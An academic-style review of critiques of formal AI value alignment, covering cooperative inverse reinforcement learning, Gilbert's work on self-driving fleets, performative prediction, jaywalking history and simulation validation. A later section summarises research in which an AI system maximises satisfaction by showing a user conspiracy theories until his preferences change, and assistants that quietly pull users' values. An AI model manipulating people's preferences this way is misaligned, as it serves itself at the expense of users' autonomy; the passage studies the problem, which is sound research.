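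The formalism trap is closest to the argument about discretisation. An employer who dismisses someone because of her race breaks the law, but dismissing her for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same, so a reward defined only on outcomes scores both dismissals equally. A designer can add the employer's reason to the state, but then somebody has to establish what the reason was, and tribunals exist partly because employers and employees disagree about that. Selbst and colleagues add that the meaning of fairness is politically contestable. Legislation, court cases and campaigns keep changing it, so a designer who writes one definition into code takes a side in an ongoing dispute.

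Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and earlier research on courts and workplaces. They don't measure how often designers make these mistakes or how much harm results, so the traps work better as a checklist than as findings about the field.

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) apply the checklist to AI safety research, including value alignment. Most of them worked in engineering or AI research at Berkeley. They credit safety researchers with questioning objectives that other engineers take as given, which is a way to avoid the framing trap, but consider them liable to fall into the formalism trap. They suggest taking the traps in reverse order, so that a team asks whether a technical solution is worth designing before it asks what to include in the model.

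### A human who knows the reward and a robot that doesn't

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot infers what someone wants by watching her. First, if the robot adopts her reward as its own, it may learn to get coffee for itself in the morning, when she would like it to bring her some. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she doesn't show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do if the pot has stood on the heat too long.

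They therefore define a game for two players, a human and a robot. The reward at each step is

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ is the human's action, aᴿ is the robot's action and θ (theta) represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot begins with only a probability for each value θ might have. At every step, both players observe the state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. Both then receive the same reward. The robot therefore does better if it finds out what θ is, and the human does better if she helps it, although nobody has programmed learning or teaching as a separate aim.

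Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that the human should not simply do what she likes best. She can make two items of office supplies, in any mixture of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts on her preference, she makes two staples and earns 1.02. A robot that assumes she is an expert acting in her own interest concludes that θ is below 0.5, makes 90 staples, and earns them 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she earns only 1, but the robot concludes that she values the two equally, makes 50 of each, and earns 50, so she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

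In the best solution to this game, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). An expert acting for herself alone would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a grid, where a simulated human steers the robot before it takes over. An "expert" human goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. An "instructive" human also visits the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot came closer to the true reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones.

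This improves on having a designer guess w. The robot remains uncertain about what the person wants, and it can learn from behaviour that would be wasteful if nobody were watching. They also prove that the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ, which makes the game far easier to solve than most games with hidden information. They concede that the solution assumes both players follow a strategy agreed beforehand, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

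Still, the robot can learn only what θ can express. In the office example, the state includes the number of paperclips and staples the human already owns, but the reward ignores it. If she had ten thousand staples and wanted no more supplies, no demonstration could teach the robot this, because under every possible θ, more supplies are better than fewer. A designer could repair the formula once somebody noticed the problem, but the game itself provides no way to notice it.

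### Gilbert's reading of the game

Thomas Gilbert makes a more general argument about what has to happen before anyone can play this game. He does not belong entirely to either camp. He co-wrote the paper by Andrus and colleagues, but he wrote his dissertation at Berkeley with support from the research centre where Russell, a co-inventor of the game, works. Dragan, another co-inventor, sat on his committee.

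Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, identifies two assumptions in the game. The first, "learnability", is that the human's demonstrations carry information about how the activity works. The second, "partial observability", is that the robot can tell the parts of her behaviour that express what she wants from the incidental parts. He argues that to meet these conditions, the human has to divide her activity into discrete tasks that she can demonstrate, and that in doing so she reinterprets it in terms of the robot's performance.

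He asks the reader to imagine a driver teaching her own self-driving car how to cruise on a motorway, pass through a four-way stop, merge into traffic and steer around cyclists. For the driver and car to play the game on a real road, they would need sensors that could follow what was happening, and somebody would have to define separate driving tasks. It is unclear how those tasks would relate to the norms road users already follow. People take extra care at a damaged junction, for instance, because they understand what the junction is for and respond to how the road ought to work, which may not be visible in its present condition.

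Gilbert describes the mathematics slightly inaccurately, which makes his objection look weaker than it is. In the formal definition, the human knows θ exactly and lacks only a direct way to pass it on, but Gilbert says the game does not assume she has an expert grasp of her own reasons. He also treats her behaviour as only partly observable, although the robot observes the whole state and every action, and only θ is hidden from it. Real drivers could not state their own θ, and no car observes everything relevant about a street, so the game differs from real driving more than he suggests.

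The game also has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, as an interesting extension, a version with several people whose aims conflict. Gilbert doubts that adding players would be enough, because a road is public infrastructure and he thinks its value is not a function of individual preferences. A city may want fewer cars in its centre even if each driver would rather drive there.

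None of this leads Gilbert to reject the formalism. He says he is not criticising what technical researchers do, and he writes of "the beauty of the paper". He admires how its inventors turned the vague question of how a machine could learn what people value into one that designers can work on, without pretending to have settled what the human or the activity must be like. A designer who tries to specify the game for driving soon discovers that nobody has agreed on what counts as a driving task or who should define it. Gilbert values the game more for helping people think about how they want a domain to work than for its promise to satisfy an individual user.

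### What a state keeps of a stop sign

Gilbert's best illustration is the stop sign. He objects that many AI designers he has met treat such things as natural features their system must cope with, like the weather, although planners put them there to tell road users how to behave towards each other. He assigns a meaning to each of the sign's main features. He does not write out a state description for a car approaching a stop sign, but a plausible one might contain the car's speed, its distance from the white line, the type of any sign ahead, and the positions and speeds of other road users. The reward might subtract 1 for each second of travel, 100 for crossing the line without stopping and 10,000 for a collision.

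| Feature of the sign | Its meaning, according to Gilbert | What this model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Pay attention | Nothing, once the camera has used the colour to find the sign |
| Octagon | This is not a "yield", "no turn" or "do not enter" sign | The label "stop sign" |
| The word STOP | Vehicles must halt completely before the line | A penalty of 100 for failing to do so |

The model includes the rule but leaves out the instruction to be alert and the reason for the sign. Planners decided what kind of road this was and what drivers had to do there so that other people could use it too, perhaps children crossing on their way to school. If a lorry knocks the sign over, a driver who knows the junction will still stop, and she may be more careful than usual. In the model, the type of sign ahead changes to "none", the penalty of 100 disappears, and the best policy is to drive straight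 through unless something is in the way.

An engineer would reply that this state is badly designed. She could store the sign's location on a map, so that the car stops even if the sign has fallen, and add a variable for the school. Both repairs would work, but if Suchman is right, there will always be more to make, since a police officer may be waving traffic through or a mother with a pram may be signalling that she will wait. An endless list of repairs can still be useful, though. Human drivers also misread junctions, and a car that handled the thousand most common cases better than they do would be worth having even if it failed in some of the others.

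A machine does not always need information about the purpose of the rule it follows. Many drivers stop at signs without knowing why the council put them up, and this does no harm as long as somebody knows and can move a sign when the school it was meant for closes. Gilbert assigns the question of what a rule is for to transport planners and public bodies, not to the car. Leaving something out of a state does harm when the machine needed it to behave well, or when the people who were keeping it in mind stop because they believe the machine has taken over.

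### All knowledge leaves things out

Engineers can also object that the critics' complaint applies to all thought, since all thought leaves things out. A map omits most of the landscape, and a doctor's diagnosis omits most of the patient. Similarly, the law on stop signs divides the continuous process of slowing down and looking around into two categories, stopping and failing to stop. A driver who checks carefully in both directions and rolls over the line at walking pace has broken the rule, while one who halts briefly while looking at her phone has obeyed it. Gilbert's own example of what machines leave out is therefore a case of people leaving something out for good reasons, because a crude rule is easy to learn and enforce.

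The critics largely accept that abstraction is necessary. Selbst and colleagues call abstractions essential to computer science, and Andrus and colleagues write that technical work "will always rely on abstraction". Discretisation is therefore not wrong in itself, but choosing the units is still a normative choice, as it is in traffic law. Legislators who choose a category know that they are making a rule, and other people can see the rule and argue about it. A driver can tell a court that a hedge hid the sign, and the court can excuse her without rewriting the law. But a pedestrian whom the robot forces off the pavement may never learn that "disturbance" was a category, and she has no one to tell that hers was worse than most.

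The critics, then, are objecting to who draws the boundary and whether others can challenge that choice. Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing it around at least one technical element and one social one, such as the risk score and the judge who reads it. They accept that a designer who included everything would lose the benefit of abstraction. Their advice is sensible, but it doesn't tell a designer which social element to include, which is usually the hard part.

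### Finer measurements and context as text

Some of the loss comes from dividing a situation too coarsely, and continuous quantities can reduce it. Chaput and colleagues observe that most work in machine ethics uses discrete domains such as the trolley problem, which would not have suited their electricity grid. If an agent can consume between 0 and 1,000 watt-hours, dividing that range into single watt-hours gives 1,001 possible actions. If the agent also decides how much to buy, it has about a million combinations to explore. They also propose replacing the labels "fair" and "unfair" with a measure such as the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for perfect inequality.

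This answers the objection that a machine must divide a smooth quantity into crude steps, but the designer still decides which quantities to measure. If one household has three units of comfort and its neighbour has one, the Gini index is 0.25, and it stays 0.25 if the two households swap places. The index therefore does not reflect whether the cold household contains a newborn baby, or whether its members turned the heating down because they like it cool. To include these facts, the designer would need another dimension rather than more decimal places, and she would first have to decide that babies, or people's own choices, should count.

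A language model poses a much more serious challenge to the argument, because nobody has to list the situations it may encounter. A user can describe the fallen sign, the school and the mother with the pram in a paragraph, and a capable model will usually take all of them into account. The model breaks the text into tokens, but these are words and fragments of words, not categories of social life. Suchman's objection in 1985 was to projects that fix the meaning of standard descriptions in advance. A model that interprets each description afresh in context doesn't need those fixed meanings, so her argument would need further work to apply to it.

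Someone still has to put the situation into words, or into pictures if the model accepts them. If a hospital gives a model its nursing records, the model receives what the record-keeping system allowed the nurses to enter, which may leave out the humour at the bedside. This is much less limiting than a fixed list of states, because a nurse can add a sentence to the record. The claim that machines need fixed units to represent situations is out of date for these models. Whether they still need fixed units to judge what is good depends on how developers train them.

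### Preference pairs, rubrics and written principles

When developers turn raters' comparisons of two answers into a reward, they usually assume that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If raters prefer A 70% of the time, the difference between the rewards comes out at about 0.85. It comes out the same whether every rater is slightly unsure and leans towards A, or 70% of raters are certain that A is right and 30% are certain that it is offensive. A developer would want to treat these cases differently, particularly if the 30% are the people the answer is about. The comparison has taken in the whole text of both answers, with all their context, and then reduced the judgement to one number.

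The number also leaves out the rater's reasons. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) distinguish values (such as equality), norms (such as disclosing one's sources) and moral judgements (such as that lying is wrong). A rater might prefer the same answer on any of these grounds, or because it was shorter. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on aligning language models with social expectations, all published between 2022 and 2025 in the main archive of their field, computational linguistics. In 75 of them, researchers treated alignment as combining and optimising preferences, and typically modelled values and norms only indirectly, through the ratings.

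The review's annotators most often labelled the behaviour a paper aimed for as "underspecified". They worked from titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may be more specific in the body, and the archive doesn't represent everything that AI companies do. Engineers could dispute in any single case that researchers optimise before anyone has said what the ratings stand for, but the finding supports the critics' claim that this happens often. Dönmez and Falenska want researchers to name the norm or value they have in mind, say whose it is, and choose a method to match, which many engineers would welcome.

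A rating rubric partly achieves this. Developers list criteria and give points for each, instead of asking which answer is better. For replies to a woman whose father has just died and who asks how to register the death, a rubric might give three points for the correct deadline, two for acknowledging the loss and one for keeping the reply short. Outsiders can read the rubric and object to it, which they can't do with a set of comparisons. But the designer is again dividing the situation up by hand. A reply that opens with a stock phrase of condolence earns the same two points as one that responds to what the woman wrote, unless the grader applies the criterion with some judgement. The points also set exchange rates, as w does, because the correct deadline counts one and a half times as much as acknowledging the loss.

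Written principles come closest to meeting Suchman's objection. A developer might tell a model to be honest and considerate and let it work out what that requires in the daughter's case. The principle then resembles Suchman's map, because it guides the model without specifying each step. In training, however, developers may have a second model judge which of two replies better fits the principle, then turn its choices into a reward. This produces another set of preference pairs, which omits reasons and disagreements just as human ratings do.

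Using principles also changes when the normative question is settled. The robot's designer settled it before the optimisation began, by deciding what counted as a disturbance. A developer who writes "be considerate" leaves most of it open, and the model's training settles it case by case, possibly without anyone deciding what consideration for a bereaved person involves. This makes the model more flexible than the robot, but its interpretation is harder to find and challenge than the robot's reward formula, where a wheelchair user could have pointed out the missing category.

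## Does building the system change the activity it was built for?

A wheelchair user who pointed out the missing category would improve the robot's reward, but only for the pavement as it was when she looked at it. Suppose the town surveys pedestrians before the delivery robots arrive and settles on the earlier figures, with w at 4 and a robot meeting someone on half its short trips, so the short route scores −4. A year later, the robots meet someone on only a quarter of these trips, and the score has risen to −3. If the people who hate stepping off the kerb now use another street or have stopped walking, the score rose because the robots drove them away, though the engineers could take it for success.

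The survey recorded what people wanted from a street without robots. Once the robots are there, people form new habits, the council writes new rules, and the values recorded in the survey may no longer fit. Gilbert makes the strongest version of this claim, writing that any technical intervention in a domain "breaks" its structure, so that people have to put it together again. This goes too far, since better brakes leave the rules of the road much as they were. The change can also be welcome. Gilbert reports that expert Go players have adopted strategies from AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and that its play has widened their sense of which moves are beautiful. The claim is most plausible for machines that many people have to adapt to whether or not they use them.

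### Scripts and self-confirming theories

In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), the French sociologist of technology Madeleine Akrich described how designers try to arrange other people's behaviour. They imagine who will use a thing and what those people can do, then build their guesses into it. Akrich called the result a script, because it assigns roles as a film script does. One of her cases was a solar lighting kit made by French designers for poorer countries. To stop users damaging it, the designers chose non-standard plugs, fixed the length of the wires and added a controller that cut the current when the battery ran low. Users who lost power in the evening complained to the local electrician, who eventually wired a bypass around the controller.

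The delivery robot also has a script, in which a pedestrian notices it coming and steps aside. Akrich's example of the electrician shows why designers shouldn't assume that people will follow a script. A script makes some behaviour easier and some harder, and designers find out afterwards which parts people have changed.

A description can have a similar effect, even if its writers only meant to describe. The sociologist Michel Callon argued in *The Laws of the Markets* (1998) that economics helps to shape the economy it studies. He and others use the term performativity for the power of a model or description to change what it describes. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance, gave the best-known example in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006).

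MacKenzie's case concerns options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a formula for what an option should cost, and an options exchange opened in Chicago. At first, prices there often differed widely from the formula's. Black sold sheets of calculated prices to traders, who used them to buy options that looked too cheap and sell ones that looked too expensive. This trading pushed market prices towards the formula's, and by the 1980s the two were close. They diverged again after the crash of October 1987, because traders began to pay more than the formula implied for protection against a steep fall.

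MacKenzie acknowledged that trading also became cheaper during those years, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions whether or not anyone was using it. His case therefore makes it likely that traders' use of the formula helped make it accurate, but does not show how much of the fit came from that use. It also shows that the effect can wear off. The period of close fit is troubling for someone designing norms, because an economist who tested the formula in 1985 would have found it accurate and could easily have missed that traders had spent a decade acting on it.

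### How streets acquired jaywalkers

Road transport has a longer history of the same kind. At the start of the twentieth century, people in American cities walked wherever they liked in the street, and children played there. The historian of technology Peter Norton, in *Fighting Traffic* (2008), describes how this changed. When cars began killing large numbers of pedestrians, newspapers and grieving families mostly blamed the drivers. In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it.

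After this fright, the industry and its allies worked to change what people thought a street was for. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was one who didn't know how to walk in a city. The word was older than the campaign, but safety drives and school lessons spread it, and in some places Boy Scouts handed cards to offenders. Los Angeles adopted an ordinance in 1925 that restricted where pedestrians could cross, and other cities followed. By about 1930, many Americans accepted that the roadway belonged mainly to cars.

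Gilbert mentions this history in passing, as something that happened after cars "broke" the roads. He also cites Norton on a dispute over pavements, which cities had reason to narrow because wider traffic lanes let more vehicles through. The word "broke" overstates the car's role. Heavy, fast cars made the old street dangerous, but the Cincinnati petitioners proposed another remedy and lost a vote on it. The case supports co-production, Jasanoff's idea that technical and social order come into being together, better than it supports the view that cars simply changed society.

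The history also shows a problem with measuring values in advance. If an engineer had asked city-dwellers in 1915 how a car should treat a child playing in the road, most would probably have said that the driver must slow down or stop. An engineer who asked again in 1935 might have heard that the child shouldn't be there. The second answer would have suited the street of 1935 better, but the motor industry had spent years helping to produce that answer.

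### Fleets as traffic management

Gilbert expects automated vehicles to change roads again, and he thinks engineers misjudge how because they compare the machine with a human driver. No single driver, however experienced, controls how traffic works, but a company with thousands of cars decides where they all go, how fast, and how they respond to everyone else. He argues that a fleet is in this respect more like a stop sign, which governs how road users behave towards each other, than like a driver who obeys the sign.

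He gives three reasons. The cars detect the street through several sensors pointing in different directions, so they don't depend on the colours and shapes that planners chose for human eyes. They drive inside a "geofence", a virtual boundary that the company settles with city planners, businesses and government agencies. They also share data, which lets the company coordinate them. In simulations that Gilbert cites, automated vehicles could control bottlenecks on a highway once they made up 10% of the traffic, because they acted as moving obstacles that other drivers had to adjust to.

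Gilbert describes research in which coordinated cars damp the waves of braking that travel backwards through dense traffic, but he also cites studies in which the default ways of routing automated cars cause large-scale congestion. His other example is closer to the question of values. People now avoid some journeys because they find them tedious. If self-driving cars make those journeys worth taking, the number of trips may rise across a whole city. A planner who asked commuters today how much they mind an hour on the road would learn how much they mind an hour of driving. They may mind an hour of sleeping or answering email in the car much less, in which case the planner would underestimate future traffic.

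Gilbert imagines a company whose fleet has served a suburb safely for years and that now wants to offer fast trips to the shops downtown. Businesses support the plan, but some planners object that the new service may interfere with bus routes that poorer commuters need to reach their jobs. The company offers to absorb the bus routes into its service, but nobody knows whether it can do this or what the fares would be. The fleet could follow every traffic law and still leave some of these commuters without a way to get to work.

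Gilbert concludes that companies such as Waymo and Tesla are really building "privatized roads". The phrase is a useful warning but literally wrong, since public bodies still own the streets and can refuse permission to use them. He grants that most of the harms he lists, such as congestion, pollution and road wear, existed long before automated cars. City officials can learn from his argument what to look out for, but it rests on simulations and thought experiments, so it doesn't establish how large the effects will be.

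### Making the street legible to the car

Companies can also make driving easier for a machine by changing what surrounds it. Ganesh examines this in *The ethical apparatus* (2021), a dissertation in cultural sciences, and argues that autonomous driving requires computing systems that translate the human world into something a car can navigate, and that the car then changes that world by acting on the translation. Ganesh's book, *Auto-Correct*, illustrates the point with a robot vacuum cleaner. The Roomba works best in rooms with right angles, few obstacles and low thresholds, so an owner may move furniture to help it clean. Ganesh's own Roomba can't cope with the layout and floors of a 1920s flat in Berlin.

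Engineers have long considered adapting roads to automated cars. The book recounts that the designer Norman Bel Geddes, who created an exhibit about future motorways for the 1939 World's Fair in New York, wanted engineers to design the car and the road together. The television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin worked on an automatic highway in the late 1950s because so many people were dying in accidents, and he thought the road should control the cars. Gilbert says China and Germany are building whole highways and urban districts with automated vehicles in mind. On such roads, he adds, planners can prevent encounters that resemble trolley problems, so nobody has to programme a car to resolve them.

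That is a strong argument for redesigning the street. A barrier between cars and children protects the children better than any theory of whom to hit. But it also stops the children from crossing, which is roughly what the parents of 1920 objected to. Ganesh concludes that attempts to govern the car by computation are turning into computational governance of the world around it. This interpretation is based on interviews, documents and crashes, and doesn't measure how much any street has changed.

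Such changes usually begin with trials on public roads. The sociologist Noortje Marres, who studied British trials of intelligent vehicles, asked in a 2020 article whether they test society as well as the technology. She advised researchers to look at how a trial redefines the relations between the people who share the street. If a trial succeeds because its organisers kept other people out of the way, its results show something about how people are displaced but little about how they would live with the vehicles. Chris Tennant and Jack Stilgoe, who work in science and technology studies, argued in *The Attachments of "Autonomous" Vehicles* (2021) that the word "autonomous" hides how much the cars depend on maps, road markings, rules and the cooperation of others. Stilgoe has also argued that the public should help decide what is learned from these experiments because it is taking part in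 them.

Driverless taxis have since become ordinary in several American cities, and some of what Marres and Stilgoe looked for in trials is now visible in daily traffic. San Francisco closed most of Market Street to private cars in 2020, and in August 2025 it began letting Waymo's taxis pick up passengers there, along with some ride-hailing cars. In Austin, the school district recorded Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked them. Waymo said its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that these requests had piled up. California's legislature also had to change the law because police had no driver to ticket. Since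 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice to the company instead.

Waymo has changed its cars too. Its managers told journalists in 2025 that they had made the cars more assertive because very cautious ones held up traffic. These events show that officials change rules to suit the fleets, and that companies also adapt their cars to traffic. They are weaker evidence about other road users, because none of them shows whether pedestrians now cross differently. Not all of them support the critics, since the recall in Austin made the cars follow an existing rule about children without changing it.

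### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Computer scientists have their own account of performativity. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces its history to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast the economy reliably, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the result. Similarly, when a traffic service reports a clear road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, with no sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after people have reacted to it.

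Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. They call a model performatively stable if it is optimal on the data that its own deployment produces. Formally, let θ be the model's settings and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using it. A stable model θ* satisfies

θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ*)

where the loss measures the model's errors. If engineers retrain a stable model on fresh data, they get the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model when the loss function is suitably curved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data.

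An invented street shows how this works. The urban planner Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that pedestrians who know a driverless car will stop for them can step out with impunity. Let y be how often cars yield, and let c be the share of pedestrians who step out in front of them, with

c = 0.2 + 0.6y

One pedestrian in five steps out if cars never yield, and four in five do if cars always yield. In between, the share who step out is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the rate at which cars yield. The designers want cars to yield as often as people step out, so after each round of observation they set the yielding rate to the share of pedestrians they just saw step out. With a rate of 0, they observe a share of 0.2. They set the rate to 0.2 and observe 0.32, then set it to 0.32 and observe 0.392. Each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5, where the rate stops changing because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5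 = 0.5. At that point, the designers' forecast of how many people will step out is exactly right, and new data give them no reason to change it.

Finding the resting point mathematically does not establish whether this is a good street. The next table compares it with two others. The error is the average squared difference between the forecast y and each pedestrian's action, which is 1 for stepping out and 0 for staying on the kerb. The last column assumes that whether a car yields is unrelated to whether the pedestrian steps out.

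| Cars yield | Pedestrians who step out | Forecasting error | Encounters where someone steps out and the car doesn't yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 0.20 | 20% |
| Half the time (stable) | 50% | 0.25 | 25% |
| Always | 80% | 0.20 | None |

On this street, the stable model has a larger forecasting error than the model at any other value of y, and it produces more dangerous encounters than cars that never yield. The designers reached it by responding honestly to the evidence at every step. Perdomo and colleagues say that a stable model isn't necessarily the best one, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

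The model with the smallest error also has problems. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a company can predict well either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. On the invented street, cars that never yield teach most pedestrians to stay on the kerb, and cars that always yield teach most of them to cross. Both policies reduce the error to 0.20, so the company cannot choose between them on accuracy, although they produce opposite kinds of street. The first resembles what motorists achieved in the 1920s. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the need for accuracy from the wish to influence the outcome, as when a doctor predicts a disease in order to prevent it. Her warnings might never come true because she is doing her job well.

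The designers' updates can also settle at different yielding rates on the same street. Suppose 10% of pedestrians step out when cars yield less than 40% of the time, 90% step out when cars yield more than 60% of the time, and the share rises steadily in between. If the designers start with cars that yield 45% of the time, their updates lower that rate to 10%, but if they start at 55%, the updates raise it to 90%. An early and perhaps careless choice therefore determines how often cars end up yielding, and the data collected afterwards make that choice look correct.

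More recent work extends the theory without addressing this problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), which mentions traffic prediction as a case, proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn from a stream of data also converges to stability. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that do well on the data they themselves bring about. Doing well means having a small loss, and someone has to choose the loss function. The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always yields the same data, whatever happened before. Researchers have proposed extensions that relax this assumption, and applying the theory to roads would require one, because the narrow pavements and jaywalking laws would remain even if a city took away its cars tomorrow.

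### Alignment when preferences can change

Alignment researchers have begun to model the same kind of feedback for what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the complaint that existing methods treat preferences as fixed. Two of the team, Russell and Dragan, helped to invent the cooperative game in which the human's θ never changes. The new paper lets θ change and lets the machine's actions change it. The transition function becomes

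T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

so the model includes the chance that an action will alter the person as well as the world. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this, and the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment, and has at least three steps to work with, its best policy is to convert him.

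This captures much of what critics say about static values. It shows formally that a machine may do well by changing its users instead of serving them, and that designers can cause this without intending it. Carroll and colleagues then compare eight definitions of alignment. A designer could judge the machine by people's preferences at the start, at each moment or at the end, or by the preferences they would have had without the machine. Every definition either permits influence that people may not want or makes the machine too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows only policies that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

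The same choices arise for the American street. Residents in 1915 would have judged the car's arrival by a standard under which children could play in the road. Many residents in 1935 would have approved of it because they had come to think the road was for cars. Judging it by what people would have wanted without cars requires imagining a history that never happened. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that picking one of these standards is a normative choice, and that the mathematics may not show which one is right, because the same influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. For example, if the first exposure had been to exercise, the change in Bob's preferences might seem like an improvement.

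Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, take the problem from one person to a society. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, give each simulated person a set of values and a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of them. The assistant draws the person back towards its estimate with strength α, while experience draws the person towards the values that suit current conditions, at rate w. The assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. If conditions drift at a steady speed v, people end up lagging behind them by

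v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With v = 0.01 and both λ and w at 0.1, the lag is 0.1 if the assistant has no influence (α = 0) and 0.5 if α is 0.4. The gap between the person and the assistant's estimate is 0.1 in both cases, so users have no sign that anything is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They also let the conditions respond to what people value, as institutions do. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.1, society changes half as fast as the outside pressure on it when α is 0, and a sixth as fast when α is 0.4.

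Scholars of co-production should recognise this last model, in which people, machines and institutions shape one another. Unlike case studies, it can also show them how small influences on each person might add up. But it assumes that any set of conditions has a best-fitting set of values, and it measures people by their distance from those values. The proposed remedy, an assistant that reduces its influence when its user has fallen behind, depends on the same measure. In a city being rebuilt for cars, a mother who still thought children should be able to play outside would count as having fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no prescriptive ethical claims and that resisting a social change can be a moral duty. Still, anyone who built the assistant would have to specify which values best fit current conditions.

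Others propose limiting a system's influence without deciding where it should lead. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) caps how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both at each step and in total over a period. Engineers could check such limits, which makes them more practical than a ban on manipulation. A town could set similar limits for its delivery robots and suspend the service if too many people changed their route to avoid the robots. But somebody has to choose the numbers and the starting point, and the limits apply equally to changes of mind produced by a good argument and by nagging.

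*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences and may ignore the rest, and that telling them apart requires knowing how the change came about. Records of what people prefer don't contain that history. A survey in 1935 could have found that most pedestrians accepted the jaywalking laws. To judge whether pedestrians had been persuaded or worn down, the researchers would have needed to know about the petition in Cincinnati, who campaigned against it, and what children had learned at school about crossing the road.

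## Why does success in simulation not count as proof for the critics?

Suppose the town builds a detailed simulator of its streets, and the delivery robot completes ten thousand trips in it without a serious incident. If the trips are independent, the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate of serious incidents is below about 3 in 10,000. But that figure applies only to the simulated streets. Before the council can apply it to the town, somebody has to check that the program runs the model correctly and that the model resembles the town. Engineers usually call the first check verification and the second validation.

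Checking a simulation's code can catch programming errors, but it can't show whether the simulation matches the street. If the penalty w for disturbing a pedestrian is 4 and a robot meets someone on half its trips, the short route should score −2 − 0.5 × 4 = −4. If a programmer types a plus instead of the second minus, the route scores 0, and the robot learns to seek out pedestrians because it earns a reward for disturbing them. Anyone who works out a few trips by hand can find this error. But to learn that real pedestrians push prams and simulated ones don't, somebody has to observe real pedestrians.

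Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers who simulate physical events can verify their code with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the bottleneck. Modellers don't even agree that validation is possible. Rykiel (1996) reviewed their writing in *Testing ecological models* and found that some called it essential, some called it impossible and others held that a model can only be shown to be wrong. Teaching notes from the University of Leeds, *Validation And Verification*, call a match between a model's output and the real system the "gold standard", but much of the critics' case is that such a match proves little.

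### Models of open systems

In the early 1990s, US agencies were using computer models to judge whether nuclear waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and modellers often called their work "verified" or "validated". In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected to both words. They argued that nobody can verify a model of an open system, because verifying a model means establishing that it is true, which takes far more than checking its code.

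A system is closed if it includes everything that could affect the result, as a mathematical proof does. Oreskes and colleagues imagine someone who says she will stay at home and work if it rains. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false. Groundwater models are incomplete in a similar way. Geologists know how porous the rock is only where someone has sampled it, and they use small samples to represent blocks that may be kilometres wide.

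A model can match the observations and still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and errors can cancel out. Suppose a trial on the town's pavements produces ten complaints per hundred short trips, and two simulators reproduce this figure exactly. The designer has now set w at 8.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Short trips on which the robot meets someone | 50% | 25% |
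| Share of those people who complain | 20% | 40% |
| Complaints per 100 trips | 10 | 10 |
| Score of the short route | −6 | −4 |
| Score of the long route | −5 | −5 |

The designer would choose the long route if she used simulator A and the short route if she used simulator B. She can't work out from the complaints which simulator is right, but she could find out by counting pedestrians for an afternoon. No such count would show whether 8 was the right penalty for disturbing a pedestrian.

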